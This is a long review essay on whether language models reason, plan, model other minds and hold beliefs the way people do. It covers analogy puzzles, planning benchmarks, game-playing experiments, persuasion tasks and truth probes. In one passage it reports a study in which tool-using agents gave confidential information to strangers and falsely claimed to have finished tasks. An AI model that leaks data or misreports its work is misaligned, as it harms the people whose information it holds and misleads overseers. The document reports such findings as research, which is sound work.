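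These results concern particular models, and accuracy has risen quickly. Keller and Eisenmann note that a language model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. A later reasoning model may decode every cipher in the 2023 tests correctly. Its accuracy would then no longer show whether it is sensitive to probability, but the number of tokens it needed still might.

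### The dispute over letter strings

In one kind of analogy problem, people are told that *a b c d* becomes *a b c e* and asked what *i j k l* becomes. Most answer *i j k m*, because they see that the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles of this kind to GPT-3 and 57 students, and reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types. They concluded that GPT-3 had learned to reason by analogy without being trained to.

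Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspected that the ordinary alphabet was too familiar. They created alphabets by moving 2 to 20 letters to different places, or by replacing letters with symbols such as punctuation marks. For instance, if *e* and *m* change places, *a b c d* becomes *a b c m*, and *i j k l* should become *i j k e*. The puzzle is unchanged, but a solver has to consult the alphabet printed above it.

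On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the new ones and worst with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. The gap was smaller on the hardest puzzles, which combined several changes, because people also did badly, with 26 per cent right compared with 20 per cent for GPT-4.

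Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came after or before a given one. The models usually answered correctly, so they could take the single step that the puzzles required. The researchers inferred that the models lacked a robust ability to reason by analogy and depended on similarity to their training data.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an early version of this research and to a similar experiment by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. They argued that an unfamiliar alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position, and that models are bad at counting. To separate counting from analogy, they let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code to look up positions, and it did about as well as people.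 Without code, it did significantly worse.

They also compared errors and found that 46 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's data. For example, someone who answered *i j k e* in the ordinary alphabet would be following the rule "change the last letter to *e*", which fits the example but isn't the intended rule. People and GPT-4 without code both did worse when a letter moved two places instead of one.

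Millière and Rathkopf treat the dispute as a case of a task demand that is harder for models to meet than for people. People also have to keep track of how far to move along the alphabet, but they can look back at the printed alphabet as often as they like. On this reading, a model that fails because it can't count may still be able to reason by analogy, much as someone who can't see the board may still know how to play chess.

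However, Webb and colleagues' control changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. They told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code, but let it write out its reasoning when it used code, which it usually did at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning rather than the code. A fairer comparison would have let GPT-4 reason in writing in both conditions, or given it a list of letter positions when it worked without code.

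Counting also can't easily explain other results in Lewis and Mitchell. They gave GPT-4 and people three-by-three grids of digits, each with a gap to fill by working out the pattern. When the gap was in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 got 81 per cent right and people got 72 per cent. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48 per cent, while people got 77 per cent. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions, so it had understood the layout. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's scores or people's.

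One explanation is that when the gap comes last, the model can fill it by continuing the text, which is what it first learned to do. Moving the gap removes that advantage without changing the pattern. If so, the model's high score on the original grids reflects both the helpful format and an ability to find patterns.

Another test asked which of two stories had the same causal structure as an original story. In data that Webb and colleagues had collected, GPT-4 was right 89 per cent of the time when the correct story came first but 61 per cent when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found no such effect of order in people. They also noticed that the correct story often matched the original sentence by sentence, so a solver could choose it without following the plot. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this clue, GPT-4's accuracy seemed to fall more than people's did.

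None of these experiments used a reasoning model, and Lewis and Mitchell left such models for later research. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a different task in which people and models had to turn relations between word meanings into strings of characters. Claude 3 matched people, but two other models did not. The survey warns against drawing general conclusions from a single set-up.

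The two sides also disagree about what they are comparing. Webb and colleagues concede that people don't write code to count a list, so their system solves the puzzles in a way no person would. Lewis and Mitchell tested the network alone, but people had the printed alphabet and plenty of time. Allowing the code makes sense for studying what an agent system can do, but not for studying how the network reasons, which would call for examining its internal steps on the puzzles it gets right.

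### Defining a concept and applying it

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a language model correctly defines a concept, such as a rhyme scheme, it may not understand the concept as a person who gave the same answer would. People tend to misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. A model could answer the questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does. The researchers call this "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

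In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to fill a gap in a poem that followed the scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. The researchers found that models often failed to recognise or produce examples of concepts they had defined correctly, including other literary terms and concepts from game theory and psychology.

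Rhyme is an awkward example because a text model has to infer how words sound from how people write about them, but game theory doesn't depend on sound. Students can also recite definitions they can't apply. It seems less human to misapply a definition and then, a moment later, correctly judge that the result breaks it. Claude's account of addition may be a related case. If a model learns to describe something and learns to do it from different parts of its training, it can be good at one without being good at the other.

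Tracing can sometimes show whether a concept plays a part in a model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant who had pain in her upper abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous condition in pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude chose loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other likely diagnosis.

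Here the network linked symptoms through the condition that explains them, as a doctor would, rather than only associating them with each other. The researchers stress that this was a simple case with textbook symptoms, and that in other cases the model combined sound steps with less sound rules of thumb. A model can therefore use a concept well in one setting and misapply it in another, so its result on one question doesn't show how it will do on the next.

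### Where models and people go wrong alike

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, many accept that if all flowers need water and roses need water, then roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. The flaw is obvious when "dogs" replaces "roses". Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgement a content effect.

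Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show content effects too. Like people, the models were more accurate when the logically correct answer matched common beliefs. They also tended to be less confident about problems that people took longer to solve.

They also used Peter Wason's card problem. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people miss the 7, but do better if the rule concerns something familiar, such as the minimum age for drinking beer. Realistic rules also helped the models, but the larger models did much better than people on this task, and their errors followed a different pattern.

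In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave reasoning models and people the same problems and compared their effort, measured by how many tokens the models wrote before answering and how long the people took. The models tended to write more on problems that took people longer. On average, the kinds of task that took people longest were also the ones on which the models wrote the most tokens.

Comparing response times and types of error is more informative than comparing scores. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how this could be done for the digit grids, by checking whether accuracy, response times and types of error change with difficulty in the same way for models and people. A match on all of these would be stronger evidence that a model reasons as people do than a match on average score alone.

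Even so, two quite different methods can take the same number of steps. Suppose two people each put ten numbered cards in order. Ann takes the cards one by one and inserts each among those she has already placed, comparing it with them from the highest down. Ben searches the whole remaining pile for the lowest card each time. If the cards start in reverse order, each of them makes 45 comparisons. With more cards, their times will rise together. But if the cards start in the correct order, Ann makes only 9 comparisons while Ben still makes 45. To tell their methods apart, an experimenter has to find a case like this, where the methods take different numbers of steps.

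Reasoning models and people may use different methods even if they take longer on the same problems. A problem with more parts takes longer by almost any method, so a correlation between a model's token use and a person's solving time rules out few methods. Shift ciphers come closer to distinguishing the methods. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview needed far more tokens for ciphers that shift letters by 12 places than for those that shift them by 13. A person who counts along the alphabet would have no reason to find 12 harder.

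Models might also share human mistakes because they learn from text by people who judged arguments by their conclusions. They could reproduce that pattern without the human process that caused it. True sentences are also usually more probable than false ones, so a network that favours probable text might accept "roses are flowers" for that reason. But people may do something similar, using what they know of the world instead of logic. The behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, though models and people differ on Wason's cards, which suggests that the likeness is only partial.

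### Written reasoning and thinking aloud

Psychologists have long studied problem solving by asking people to think aloud as they work. A reasoning model's chain of thought looks like the same kind of record. In 2025, Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of record using a list of elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking progress and working backwards from the goal.

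Researchers found that people more often assessed their own progress and organised a problem into levels, while models more often went straight from one step to the next. On open-ended problems, models narrowed their range of approaches, although a wider range tended to be associated with success. When the researchers prompted models to follow the structures associated with success, the models often did better, so they had some abilities that they didn't use unprompted.

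This comparison depends on how accurate and complete the records are. People can't put everything they think into words, and speaking may change how they work. A model's written steps can leave out what led to its answer, or even give a made-up account of it, as with Claude's calculator. Developers reward a reasoning model for correct answers, whereas people thinking aloud are trying to be informative. The two texts could therefore differ because they serve different purposes.

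Models' apparent moments of human-like insight may also be misleading. A chain of thought sometimes contains a phrase such as "wait", followed by a change of approach. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined these shifts in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, counting them only if the text contained such a phrase and the plan also changed. By this definition shifts were uncommon, and on one set of puzzles GPT-4o made them in about 1.5 to 3 per cent of its attempts. Answers that followed a shift were usually less accurate than the rest.

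People's solutions tend to be correct more often when they come with a feeling of sudden insight than when people reach them step by step. The comparison with models isn't exact, because a person in trouble may also change plan and still fail, and a text doesn't reveal any feeling. But the word "wait" in a chain of thought is no good reason to expect that the model has just understood something.

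### Predicting what people will choose

Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a model built from Llama, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It still predicted choices well when an experiment had a new cover story or a different task structure. They found that this training also made the model's internal activity more useful for predicting human brain activity, although they had not trained it on brain data. They presented Centaur as a step towards a single theory of human cognition.

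Critics reply that a model can predict people's choices without explaining them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory test and found that it could repeat lists of digits far longer than any person can remember. Limited memory shapes how people reason, so a model without that limit can't be choosing the way they do. Centaur also succeeded when experimenters removed or changed the instructions, which is further evidence of a difference because a person would have behaved differently.

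The usual test may also overstate how closely Centaur matches human behaviour. Centaur is usually given all of a participant's earlier choices and predicts only the next one. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, and a program can learn to predict this without modelling why she prefers it. A harder test is to have Centaur make every choice in an experiment, so that its later choices depend on its own earlier ones. Sabine Namazova and colleagues tried this and found that its behaviour differed from people's in ways that the usual scores had not shown.

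Binz and colleagues can answer that any theory starts by fitting data, and that Centaur helps to find regularities that simpler models miss. They improved a simple model of how people choose between products by looking for choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model did not. That use doesn't require Centaur to think as people do. To claim that it does, a psychologist would have to give it tasks on which a limited memory leads to particular mistakes, and check whether Centaur makes them.

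## Whether models plan, and act on what they know about others

Predicting which option a person will choose, as Centaur does, is different from choosing one. Most accounts of agency require a system to choose an action because of the result it expects, as Maxi does when he goes to the blue cupboard for his chocolate. Planning, one of Dung's five dimensions of agency, involves choosing a series of actions this way.

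In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and use it to try out alternatives before acting. A system that plans in this sense represents the outcomes of different actions and compares those outcomes. But a system can reach a goal that takes many steps without planning. For example, a coding agent may repair a program by changing a line, running the tests and reacting to whatever fails.

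### Blocks, maps and towers

In a task called Blocksworld, a hand rearranges blocks one at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. In a problem from *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), block 3 rests on block 1, which rests on block 4, and block 2 stands alone on the table. The goal is to have 2 on 4 and 3 on 1. Block 3 is already on block 1, but the hand has to take it off to move block 1 and reach block 4. A solver that only made moves that brought the blocks closer to the goal would never make that first move. Once block 4 is clear, the hand can put 2 on 4 and return 3 to 1.

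Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues used this task in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests. Even GPT-4, the better of the two models in their initial experiments, did badly on most of the Blocksworld tests. They also tested disguised versions of the task with the same rules. Mystery Blocksworld replaces terms such as "pick up" with unrelated words, and a randomised version replaces them with meaningless strings. Every version is equally hard for a program that works from the rules alone. Language models did much worse on the disguised versions, which suggests that they relied on familiar plans rather than the rules.

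*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) repeated the test with OpenAI's o1 reasoning models. o1 solved 247 of 600 Mystery problems with one worked example in the prompt, and 224 of 600 randomised ones without an example. It took an average of 82 seconds per Mystery problem and 111 seconds per randomised one. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved all 600 of each in about a quarter of a second per problem.

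Recall of familiar plans doesn't easily explain o1's 224 successes, because random strings have no plans associated with them. Its failures don't show that it plans differently from people, who would probably also do worse with disguised names, as they do on Wason's card problem when the rule is abstract. *LLMs Still Can't Plan* suggests a better test for models without o1's training. If those models can put reasoning steps together, they should do nearly as well on the disguised problems as on the originals once the prompt translates the names back. These scores date from 2024 and are for models working alone. An agent system could call Fast Downward, and its model would then only need to describe the problem correctly.

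Planning a route requires knowing how places connect. Edward Tolman showed in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar test from 2023, in which Ida Momennejad and colleagues asked language models for routes, shortcuts and detours. The best models of the time, including GPT-4, gave routes that didn't exist and got caught in loops.

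Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a related weakness in networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly on ordinary rides, though they failed when the researchers added valid but unusual detours. A street map reconstructed from the networks' predictions was full of impossible streets. The training data seem to matter a lot, because a network trained on random Othello games passed the same kind of test, while one trained on championship games did not. Random play reaches positions that good players avoid. Similarly, a network that has only seen sensible routes may have learned too little about other streets to plan a new route when a road is closed.

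In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., Apple, 2025) reported that reasoning models solved small towers but failed completely above a certain size. Critics replied that the models ran out of room to write out the moves, since a tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. They also pointed out that models could write a short program that printed all the moves.

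Limits on output length can't explain mistakes that models make well before reaching them. But a solver that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of completing a 1,023-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle without an error. A well-known procedure also gives each next move, so a long puzzle tests whether a solver can follow that procedure accurately more than whether it can plan.

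The research organisation METR also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Newer models have much longer time horizons than older ones. However, most of METR's tasks involve software, and a program can usually check the result. An agent could complete a long task by reacting to one error after another, so its time horizon doesn't measure how far ahead it plans.

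### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. They wanted to find out whether a model that produces one token at a time looks ahead to a rhyme, or writes most of the second line before looking for one. Features for possible rhyming words became active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. When one first line ended in "grab it", these features included "rabbit" and "habit".

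The researchers then suppressed the word Claude was going to use, or inserted another, and Claude wrote a different second line. With "rabbit" suppressed, the line ended in "habit". The network had therefore selected an ending in advance and used it to choose the words before it. Van Duijn and colleagues take this as some evidence for a limited form of the planning that Craik described.

The experiment shows that a system trained to predict the next token can plan beyond it. But the plan covered a single line, and nothing could go wrong before the rhyme. In Blocksworld, a solver has to work out what each move makes possible or impossible, and the couplets give no evidence that Claude can do that.

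People don't search very far ahead either. Most people who know the rules of chess struggle to play out even a few moves in their heads. Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters looked hardly further ahead than weaker players but considered better moves. In an experiment that Quentin Huys and colleagues published in 2012, people tended to stop considering a sequence of choices once it led to a large loss, even when later gains would have more than made up for it. A shallow search or a shortcut therefore doesn't distinguish a model from a person. Researchers could instead check whether models take the same shortcuts, for example by giving them problems in which the best plan starts with a loss.

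### Walking into a wall

An agent can represent its situation correctly and still choose badly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They put it in a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole maze and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred from its moves how much it valued each position.

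They then calculated the "belief–action gap", which is the expected value the model loses by not taking the best action given its own estimate of where it is. As an invented example, suppose the activations give a probability of 70 per cent to one cell and 30 per cent to another. Moving right is worth 10 from the first cell and 0 from the second, while moving up is worth 4 and 8. Moving right then has an expected value of 7 and moving up 5.2, so a model that moves up has a gap of 1.8.

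The calculation separates this gap from the loss caused by uncertainty. A model that knew which cell it was in could always pick the better move and would average 9.4. Without that knowledge, it would average 2.4 less, even if it made the best use of the information it had.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The model's moves fitted its estimated position better after reasoning, even though that estimate had become vaguer. On positions not used to train the probes, their best guess from the activations was within one cell of the right answer 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent after it. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into the wall.

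The size of the gap depends on how well the researchers inferred what the model valued. Their estimates predicted 45.2 per cent of its moves after reasoning but only 29.2 per cent before it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Some of the gap before reasoning may therefore come from errors in the estimates. The wall collisions don't depend on these estimates, but there are only three.

Okcu and colleagues also made the model choose a move at many points during its reasoning. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through, hundreds of tokens before a decision appeared in the text. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it made the move that fitted that reasoning. Editing its activations had much less effect. A chain of thought can therefore help determine what a model does, even if it is a poor record of how the model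 decided.

### Predicting a move and answering it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal theory of mind", the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional theory of mind", the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. False-belief tasks test only prediction, because we assume that a person who can predict what others will do will also adapt to them. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this about language models.

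Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who made the same move every time. Literal theory of mind was measured by the percentage of the opponent's moves that a model predicted correctly. Functional theory of mind was measured by regret, the reward the best possible play would have earned minus the reward the model earned. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, playing paper earns 1 point a round, while mixing the three moves evenly earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point a round.

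The table also gives the regret each model would have had if it had chosen the best response to its own predictions. The simple program in the first row learned by counting the opponent's moves and trying out different moves of its own.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
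| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but did little better than someone choosing moves at random. Playing the three moves equally often is the recommended strategy in game theory against an opponent who may exploit any pattern, so the model may have learned it from its training text, but it is a bad way to play against someone who always chooses rock.

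Models still made poor moves when they had a prediction of the opponent's move to work from. When Riemer and colleagues had Mixtral predict the opponent's move before each of its own, 92 per cent of the predictions were right, but its regret was still 0.643. When they told Llama 3 what the opponent was about to play, its regret was 0.238, higher than that of the simple program, which had to work out the opponent's play for itself.

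DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the four, showed the opposite pattern, playing better than the simple program but predicting much worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar pattern in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game. A model can apparently respond well to an opponent without being able to predict what the opponent will do. But when the opponent reacted to DeepSeek-R1's previous moves, the model's regret rose to 0.906.

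Other games reward cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Nicolò Fontana and colleagues used in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that after its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round. GPT-4 may have failed to understand that its partner had gone back to cooperating, or it may have understood this and defected to earn more points. With Fontana's payoffs, defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns 5 points a round instead of 3.

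GPT-4's mistakes are harder to justify in a game where two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. People who play repeatedly usually take turns. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, although it could predict, when asked, that its partner would alternate. When Akata and colleagues prompted it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it coordinated much better, and people who played with it were more likely to think they were playing with a person. The same kind of prompt did little for Mixtral in rock-paper-scissors, so its effect depends on the model and perhaps on the game.

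In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. A player who learns that one of her cards is red has to work out why her partner used a hint on that. Models needed explicit reasoning steps to play reasonably, which again suggests that they could make some of the necessary inferences, but not unprompted.

### Choosing what to tell someone

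*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which a persuader has to change what a target believes. The persuader tries to get the target to choose one of three proposals, for example about AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four.

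Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose A. The task is designed so that the target prefers C at first, would prefer B if it knew everything, and will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and not the others. The persuader can't lie, so it must choose which facts to reveal based on what the target already knows and likes.

The target was a program that chose rationally, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. In half the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the rest, the persuader had to ask. People succeeded 22 per cent of the time when they could see this information and 29 per cent when it was hidden. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78 per cent of the time when it could see the information, but did no better than chance when the information was hidden.

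*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a newer model, o3. The researchers then replaced the program with people. In one experiment, these people played someone with assigned values, and in another they chose according to their own.

| Target | People, information hidden | o3, information hidden | People, information visible | o3, information visible |
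|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

With human targets, o3 no longer did worse than people when the information was hidden, and it did significantly better when the information was visible. The samples were small, and the 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games.

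People and o3 also persuaded differently. When the information was hidden and the target was the program, human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions a game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. When the targets were people playing assigned roles, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games and still succeeded about half the time. Moore and colleagues infer that people understand how beliefs and desires cause choices, while o3 relies on associations and can persuade without working out what a particular person thinks.

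Their data also suggest that people often persuade this way. The researchers calculated how often the rational program would have been persuaded by what the human targets were told. In the games with assigned values and hidden information, the figure was 2 per cent for both o3 and human persuaders. Human targets volunteered information and sometimes picked the persuader's favourite when they lost nothing by it, so neither kind of persuader needed a careful plan. The main evidence for a difference is therefore the first experiment, where people had to plan and some of them did. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed there for other reasons, such as limited memory or difficulty with such an uncooperative partner.

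### Newer tests

Yuling Gu and colleagues' SimpleToM stories test whether models can use what they know about someone's mind to predict what she will do. In one, a shopper picks up a tube of crisps without knowing that they have gone mouldy. Models usually say correctly that she doesn't know about the mould, but they do much worse when asked whether she will pay for the crisps or complain. *DialToM* (2026) describes such tests as measuring functional theory of mind. By Riemer and colleagues' definition, though, predicting what the shopper does is still literal theory of mind, and a model would show functional theory of mind if it warned her.

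*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested whether 16 models that process both images and text could coordinate using nonverbal signals, with 200 trials per model. Instructing the models to reason to a particular depth about one another's beliefs did not reliably change what they did. Most failed to produce signals that pointed consistently in one direction. When signals were present, the models that received them failed to interpret them and act on them. Even a model that signalled well would therefore have had little success with these partners.

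Extra reasoning doesn't always help. Van Duijn and colleagues describe Decrypto, a word-guessing game in which language models did worse than people and even simple programs that compare word meanings. Models trained to reason did worse than older models without that training. In other experiments, accuracy on theory-of-mind questions tended to fall as the chains of thought grew longer, and nobody has yet explained why.

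There is less evidence about agent systems with memory and tools. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, stored memories and control of their own files. Some requests were ordinary, and others were meant to mislead the agents. The agents gave confidential information to strangers, and some said they had finished a task when the files showed they hadn't. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the agents regularly misrepresented whom they were working for and what other people knew. But the study had no human comparison group, and people also give secrets to confident strangers. An agent might also have known that a stranger shouldn't see a file and sent it anyway because it was trained to follow instructions.

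### An ability, a prompt or a goal

A model that knows something but doesn't act on it may lack an ability, in which case a better prompt shouldn't help much. If it has the ability but needs a prompt to use it, a better prompt should help. The model may also have a different goal from the one the experimenters assume, in which case its behaviour should change when they change what it is supposed to achieve.

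Moore and colleagues tried several changes to the version of MindGames in which o1-preview couldn't see the target's information. Telling the model that it might want to ask questions didn't help. It won 60 per cent of the time after seeing an example of a successful game, and 80 per cent when it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. The second figure is about as high as when it could see the target's information. There were only 20 games of each kind, but the improvement was large. o1-preview could evidently use the answers once it asked the right questions.

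Models without reasoning training also asked more questions after these changes, but they didn't win more often. They seem to have been unable to use the answers to work out what to reveal. So the same failure had different causes in different models.

Even for o1-preview, the forced choice did more than prompt an existing ability. It offered a question as an option on every turn, so the model never had to realise that it needed to ask. Moore and colleagues consider this realisation an essential part of theory of mind, because someone who asks the right question must already have some idea of how the other person decides. If they are right, o1-preview lacked part of theory of mind, but if recognising the need to ask is a separate skill, as counting may be in the letter-string puzzles, it only lacked a prompt. More games won't settle this, because the answer depends on how coarsely we describe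 the ability.

A missing goal may explain part of the result in rock-paper-scissors. Llama 2 was a base model, trained only to continue text, so there is little reason to expect it to try to win. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 the opponent's next move and also stressed that it should maximise its reward, its regret fell from 0.238 to 0.153, but it still did worse than the simple program. The remaining mistakes must have come from failures to use this information to choose the right move.

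In MindGames, the persuader has to hold facts back whether or not it can see the target's information. o3 often did so when the information was visible, but revealed many facts when it was hidden. o1-preview revealed too much about an eighth of the time when the information was hidden and almost never when it was visible. Developers train assistants to be open and helpful, so a conflict of goals might also explain why o3 revealed so much, but a general reluctance to conceal things would have affected both conditions.

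A network may also represent what someone believes without that representation affecting how it acts, a possibility that is hard to test with prompts. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use such information only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. They propose changing the network's representation of another player's beliefs during a game such as Hanabi, where nobody asks about beliefs, and seeing whether the model plays differently. To their knowledge, nobody has done this.

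The closest test so far is the maze experiment, in which Okcu and colleagues edited the model's activations and gained little control over its moves. But the information they edited may not have influenced the model's choices, or the network may have used another, unedited copy of it.

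## Whether models have beliefs and goals of their own

On the standard account of action, an agent acts on beliefs and desires of its own. A program that wanted nothing would not be an agent on this account, but it could still predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, because that takes only information about his beliefs and desires. The two-year-old who helps to lay the table would probably fail a false-belief test, but she is an agent, because she fetches a spoon when she wants one on the table and thinks there are more in the drawer. However well language models understand other people, we still have to ask whether beliefs and goals explain what the models themselves do.

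### What would count as a belief

One way to find out what people believe is to offer them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains tomorrow than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can examine a network far more closely than a brain, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside it for a representation of truth, meaning an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They think such a state can be called a belief to the extent that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

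Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, since otherwise true beliefs couldn't help explain why the model does well. Researchers can only check this on settled facts, which tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlates with truth only in simple positive sentences.

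Coherence means that the marks are consistent with each other. If the network marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same mark. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to look for beliefs without telling their probe which sentences were true. Herrmann and Levinstein object that too many properties other than truth are coherent in the same way. For instance, the beliefs of most Westerners also form a fairly consistent set.

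Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for every topic, so a probe trained on sentences about cities should also work on sentences about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement partly because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. They accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way, so a model that fails the requirement could still have beliefs, though they would be hard to find.

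The last requirement, use, is that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. This comes closest to what Davidson wanted. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If an experimenter then shifted the activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and the model recommended the newspaper instead, that would be evidence that the belief had guided its advice.

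### What decoding and intervention have tested

Researchers have mainly used decoding to test accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in a network's activity that separates true from false statements could differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities, which counts against both coherence and uniformity. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more consistent directions, but only in more capable models. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of them and on question answering. The earlier failures may therefore have been due as much to weak models as to the method. According to the paper, however, the probes may not measure truth itself.

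Exact coherence still seems rare. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models' probabilities were from the nearest coherent set, using claims that were true, false or neither. In a simplified example, a model that gives a claim a 70 per cent chance of being true and a 40 per cent chance of being false is incoherent, but lowering each figure by five percentage points would fix it. Most of the adjustments the models needed were modest. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, so modest incoherence is a weak reason to deny that models have beliefs.

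To test whether a model uses an internal representation of truth, researchers have to alter that representation and see whether the model's answers change. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false, altered the activations that seemed to encode truth, and found large effects on the answers. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a similar procedure in which the model answers "Yes" or "No" to a statement. Adding the supposed truth direction to the model's activations should change its answer to a false statement from "No" to "Yes". Removing the direction should change its answer to a true statement from "Yes" to "No".

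But a direction that made the model more likely to agree with anything would have the same effects. One could tell a truth direction from an agreement direction by asking the model whether the statement is false. Adding the truth direction should then produce "No", while adding the agreement direction should produce "Yes".

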